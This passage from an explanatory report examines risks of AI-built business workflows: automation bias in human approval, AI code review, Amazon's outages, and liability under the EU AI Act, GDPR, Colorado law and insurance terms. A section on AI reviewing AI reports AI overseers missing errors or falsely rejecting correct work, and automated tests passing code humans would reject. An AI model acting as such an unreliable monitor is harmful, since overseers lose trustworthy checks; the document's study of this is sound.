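In the small county, an alert on total refusals would not go off, but one on refusals to households with a disabled member probably would in the first month. Real refusals also vary for other reasons, such as seasonal work, so the true ranges are wider. The usual figures have to come from the old process, because a workflow that has been wrong since its first day will look normal compared with its own past results. Somebody also has to read the alerts. At Knight Capital, 97 emails about Power Peg went unread.

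### Stopping and undoing

Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes, but correcting it took five days. A fast alert is of little use if nobody can stop the workflow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for deciding in advance who can do what. In its recruitment example, the person handling an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation, while the people overseeing the whole system can switch it off.

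Undoing the damage is harder and depends on preparation. A company can set its workflow to hold payments until 4 p.m. instead of sending them at once, which gives the bookkeeper a few hours to cancel a duplicate. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. A backup that the workflow's login can't delete would make recovery more reliable.

A benefits office can restore support and pay arrears only if its logs record the figures and the version of the rule behind each decision. The clinic needs logs too, but they should hold patient numbers instead of full records, which would create another copy to protect. Nothing can undo a disclosure, so the checks before launch matter most for patient records.

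### Does a person's approval catch the errors?

The most commonly proposed safeguard against all these risks is to have a person approve each payment or refusal. Regulators often ask for this step, but few public n8n templates include it. It depends on people noticing when the machine is wrong, and in experiments they often don't. Psychologists call this tendency to accept automated recommendations "automation bias".

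In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
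|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they didn't lack evidence. The system was simulated, and real products may affect doctors differently. A payments workflow would also be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and its errors could be harder to spot because reviewers get used to agreeing.

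Training doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered plan for a randomized trial, describes 50 physicians who completed a course on what AI models can do and how to evaluate their output, then diagnosed cases with optional advice from an AI model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, there were six cases, and half the physicians received advice with planted errors on three of them. Those physicians averaged 73.3% accuracy, against 84.9% for the others. The newsletter calls this a 14-point drop, which may be an adjusted figure. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, accuracy on the cases with errors was about 62%.

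Evidence from lending is closer to the workflows here. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a loan or job 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

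According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases and were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Someone choosing at random would agree with the advice about half the time. An approval step should reject bad advice more often than good advice, and this one didn't. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

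Some evidence is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes showed no detectable sign of copying the chatbot's assessments. That doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbot was accurate.

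### Reviewing code that arrives faster

Approval can also come earlier, when a colleague reviews new code before it goes live. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which others can comment on, approve or reject.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. They did so in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

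The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

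Silent approvals, where a person clicks "approve" without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, the typical reviewer was giving about twice as many silent approvals.

Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss defects and outages. They would also miss silent failures, because developers don't reverse a change that seems to work. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may not be typical.

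Evidence from wider samples is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these pull requests passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. An office worker who edits a payment workflow they didn't build is in much the same position.

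### AI that reviews AI

AI reviewers can read every change without getting tired, but there is limited evidence on which errors they catch. At Moonwell, GitHub's Copilot did not catch the incorrect price.

AI reviewers can also raise false alarms. *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments in which AI models checked work on compliance tasks. Long accounts of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they didn't make the models miss errors. A single label removed part of the effect on rejections. In a benefits office, each false alarm would take up staff time, and staff who see many of them may start to ignore real alarms.

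Any automated check can pass work that a person would reject. Nolan reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that passed a prominent industry test.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked customers out of checkout for about six hours, according to the Financial Times. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference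 before a meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon denies much of this. It says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It also says only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

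If Amazon is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied to that incident. A senior reviewer might have recognized the outdated advice, but tighter limits on what one engineer's change could affect would have reduced the damage even if the reviewer had missed it.

Amazon introduced compulsory peer review for access to production systems after an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times linked the outage to an AI coding tool, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. NDTV, citing Business Insider, also reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems, during which engineers need two reviews before a change goes live. These measures apply whether or not AI wrote the code. Amazon has published no figures on whether they reduced outages.

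### What an approver needs

Defenders of approval steps can reply that most failures involve reviewers who had no real chance to object. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, which is too short for a review. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong about half as often when employees took part, but 44% of those findings were still wrong. The defenders' point is fair, and the research gives some idea of what reviewers need to have a real chance to object.

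Reviewers first need enough time. If the benefits office refuses 800 households a month and a caseworker takes 15 minutes to check each refusal against the file, the checks take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. If the office gives this work to someone with only an hour a day to spare, refusals will be approved without a proper check. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, and deciding beforehand which changes can go ahead without human review.

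Reviewers also need something they can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. A manager can compare an invoice's bank details with last month's in seconds, so an approval screen that shows both gives them a good chance of stopping the fraud, while one that shows only "$9,400, approve?" gives them almost none. For a SNAP refusal, the screen could show each household member's age and which income tests the code applied. The caseworker could also work out the household's income before seeing the workflow's figure, to avoid anchoring on it.

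It is harder to give reviewers the authority to overrule the AI. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that duty into questions an organization can ask itself, including whether reviewers can overrule the system outside a fixed list of exceptions, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether disagreements lead to changes in the system. A caseworker who overturns the same kind of refusal five times in a week has found a faulty rule, but other households benefit only if someone corrects it.

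The benefits of good review conditions can fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits. An office can test whether its reviewers are still catching errors by adding made-up cases with known errors, say 20 a month, and blocking those cases from going any further. If the reviewers stop only 12, the approval step is letting through about 40% of errors like those.

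## Who is responsible for a workflow that nobody on staff coded?

When every check misses an error, someone is still responsible for the harm it causes. Suppose the lender had hired a contractor to build the loan filter that counted only wages and refused an applicant who lived partly on disability benefits. The lender's manager set the policy, the contractor typed the prompt, an AI model wrote the faulty comparison, and an automation platform ran it, but the applicant dealt only with the lender.

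A credit applicant whose public-assistance income isn't counted usually has a claim against the lender, because the duty to count it falls on whoever grants the credit. Similarly, a clinic owes its patients privacy, and a state agency owes a refused household a hearing. Legislators attach these duties to the organization because it chose to handle the loans or records and because the person harmed can find it. The organization keeps these duties when it hires someone else to do the work. A bank is responsible for what its suppliers do, and the contracts HIPAA requires give a clinic's vendors duties in addition to the clinic's own.

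Blaming the software has not worked well either. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Although that chatbot wrote no code, a company that blamed the model that wrote its workflow would probably lose too.

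An employee who uses AI to build a workflow seldom pays for the harm it causes. Courts generally hold employers liable for mistakes staff make in the course of their jobs, even when the employee told no one about the workflow.

### When a contractor builds it

Deloitte's work on state Medicaid systems is another precedent from human-written software, and it shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. Pradhan and Liss (2024) report in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems. A Deloitte executive told them, "They're not Deloitte systems", arguing that the states own them and decide the policies. Recipients who sued in Tennessee and Rhode Island didn't name Deloitte as a defendant.

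In Tennessee, a mother of five lost her health coverage for nearly two months, and a hospital cancelled her surgeries. A state official attributed this to missteps by both the state and Deloitte. They had jointly designed the rules for moving data into the new system, and those rules merged her family with another one. A worker had also made a typing error two years earlier.

An organization that pays for a contractor's mistake can try to recover the money under the contract, but it may not get much. Colorado's auditors found errors in 67% of the Medicaid notices they sampled in 2020. After negotiations that an official called "heated," Deloitte gave the state a $5 million credit, about 1.4% of a contract that Pradhan and Liss put at $354.4 million. In 2023 auditors found problems in 90% of sampled notices.

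A clinic that hires a freelancer has less bargaining power than a state, and the freelancer may have no money to pay damages. The clinic's contract should at least require the freelancer to hand over the workflow's file, its earlier versions and the test cases. Otherwise the clinic may be responsible for software it can't inspect.

### What the toolmakers' terms cover

Under the terms OpenAI published for individual users in late 2024, users owned the output and had to check its accuracy. They were not allowed to use output about a person to make credit, medical, insurance or similar decisions about that person. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. If the bookkeeper had built the invoice workflow on a $20-a-month subscription, the cap would have been $240, while the duplicate payment was $48,250. Business contracts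 differ, but their indemnities mostly cover copyright claims rather than wrong results.

The ban on decisions about people applies more clearly to a workflow step run by a model than to generated code. A model that reads an applicant's file and recommends refusal produces output about that person, while a line of code that compares any applicant's wages with $2,500 arguably doesn't.

App builders take a similar position on apps left open to the public. Lovable holds its customers responsible. Replit's chief executive told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44's spokesperson compared viewing an open app to viewing a public web page, which nobody would call a breach.

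### Should makers of unsafe defaults share the cost?

The platforms' argument is reasonable for an app that someone meant to publish, such as a game or a shop. A platform can't always tell which apps hold medical notes, but the clinic knows what it has loaded.

But these companies sell to people who can't be expected to know what to check. Dor Zvi, who runs the security firm Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about role-based access. His firm sells monitoring software, which gives him a commercial interest, but his point makes economic sense because one company can change a default setting once, while thousands of customers would each have to learn that the setting exists. Supabase closed new tables by default in May 2026, about a year after the weakness in Lovable's apps became public. It could have done so earlier, and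 having to pay part of the cost of leaks might have given it a reason to.

The same argument doesn't extend to every error. A sensible dividing line is whether the toolmaker could have seen the fault without knowing the customer's business. It could have seen an open database or a browser page that contains a secret key. It couldn't have seen the missing SNAP exemption, because only the benefits office could have known that its rule was incomplete. A payment connector that retries without a stable idempotency key falls in between. The toolmaker can't know which invoices are genuine, but it does know that bank replies sometimes get lost.

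One way to divide responsibility is to hold the organization liable to the person harmed and let it recover part of the cost from the toolmaker. Current contract terms mostly prevent this recovery, and few laws override them.

### Laws that cut across the sectors

Four newer laws apply to more than one sector, and three of them can reach software that uses no AI when it runs:

| Law | Duties start | Does it reach a workflow of fixed rules? |
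|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | May 2018 | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | For products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (EU) | 2 December 2027 | Doubtful |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as documentation, logging and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness for purposes other than detecting fraud, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The high-risk list doesn't include paying invoices or reminding clinicians about blood tests, although AI in a medical device can be high-risk under a separate rule. Draft guidance limits the credit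 category to services people need, such as a bank account or mortgage, and leaves out premium credit cards, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A lender could therefore launch a scoring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties by not changing its design significantly. Asking a model to regenerate the tool might count as a significant change.

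The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover the finished renewal workflow, which runs on fixed rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. That definition describes the system in use, and this one only compares numbers. Recital 12, an introductory passage, also excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by natural persons, as Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains. As with OMB's exclusion for US federal agencies, it is unclear whether this exclusion covers rules written by a model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that not every automated decision system falls under the Act.

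If a language model decides whether a household qualifies, the system is almost certainly high-risk, even if a caseworker must approve the decision, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Purely preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents, are exempt, according to another firm, ADVANT Nctm. Reading the income on a pay slip is a borderline case because the step makes no judgement about the household, but a misread digit can decide the outcome.

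The Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually whoever developed the system, and fewer on the "deployer" that uses it. A deployer can become the provider by changing the system's intended purpose. For example, a lender that uses a general-purpose AI tool to score borrowers may take on the provider's duties.

However, the draft guidelines would limit how far toolmakers can shift that burden. A company that presents its product as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be treated as offering a high-risk system. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many general-purpose providers advertise uses such as recruitment and public-sector decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end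 of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organization can make such decisions if a law authorizes them, a contract with the person requires them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision before a human.

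Article 22 doesn't depend on AI, so a workflow that refuses a loan based on one fixed comparison is as much an automated decision as one that uses a language model.

A German lender refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not have explained it.

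A contractor that runs a generated scoring workflow for several lenders could be in SCHUFA's position, with its own duties to applicants it has never dealt with. The ruling also makes it risky to rely on an employee who approves every score without reviewing it.

### EU product liability

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to escape liability to the injured person.

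The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither a company that pays an invoice twice nor a family that loses its food assistance can claim compensation under it. A leak of patient records doesn't qualify by itself either.

A patient who became seriously ill because the clinic's list left her out might have a claim, possibly even against the clinic. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, which could cover a clinic whose manager created the workflow by typing one sentence. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the older rules still apply to earlier products.

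### What became of Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed one of the first broad US state laws on AI in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems every year. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement during a legal challenge (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that dropped both requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

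The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers any technology that computes an output from personal data to help decide matters such as lending, insurance or public benefits. The definition doesn't mention AI, so the generated loan filter falls under it. A lender must tell applicants that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain the technology's role and how to ask for details, including the version number. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence and not default to the system's output.

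Colorado's law covers renewals of public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", so it is unclear whether state agencies count. It exempts most decisions by HIPAA-covered health providers.

The law requires developers to describe a system's limits and known risks, but a company that builds a tool only for its own use isn't a developer. The maker of the AI model probably isn't one either, unless it offered its model for such decisions. A lender's homemade filter could therefore have no developer, and nobody would have to document its limits. The lender would still have to keep compliance records for three years.

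A contractor that sells the filter counts as a developer. If an applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court assigns the contractor and the lender their shares of the fault. Contract clauses that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. The new law gives applicants no additional right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review requirements.

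### Trade secrets

A person can't contest a calculation without seeing it. In Arkansas, nobody on the state's staff could explain the home-care algorithm, but other organizations have refused to explain theirs. The German credit agency SCHUFA cited trade secrecy when it declined to tell a woman how it weighted the information behind her score. When Idaho cut Medicaid support for people with developmental disabilities, the state also claimed that its formula was a trade secret. After a court ordered disclosure, lawyers found a spreadsheet with serious errors, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the method violated due process. Although people built that spreadsheet, the case is a precedent for disputes over AI-generated workflows.

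In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to withhold explanations as trade secrets. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, and the court ruled that the credit-scoring firm involved had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

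Colorado's law is weaker on this point. A lender can withhold trade secrets from a refused applicant as long as it tells the applicant it has done so, and no regulator automatically checks.

When an organization generates its own workflow, no vendor can claim that the rules are secret, and the organization can open the file that contains them. A contractor might still claim to own that file, so the contract should give the organization the right to show it to anyone who appeals a decision.

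### What insurers exclude

Insurance could cover some of these losses, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that remove cover for certain injuries and losses arising from generative AI. The clauses come from Verisk, a company that drafts much of the industry's policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, meant for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them to the policy.

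A workflow of fixed rules may not be AI under the AI Act, but if a model wrote the rules, an insurer can argue that an exclusion for losses "arising out of" generative AI applies. US courts often read that phrase broadly, so the argument could succeed, though it is largely untested for generated code.

General liability insurance wouldn't usually cover a double payment, because it mainly covers injury and property damage. The bookkeeper's company would need to check its crime, cyber or professional policies, each of which has its own conditions. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. Any insurer may ask on the application form whether the company uses AI, and a wrong answer can put the cover at risk. If a contractor set up the invoice workflow, the company may not know the right answer.
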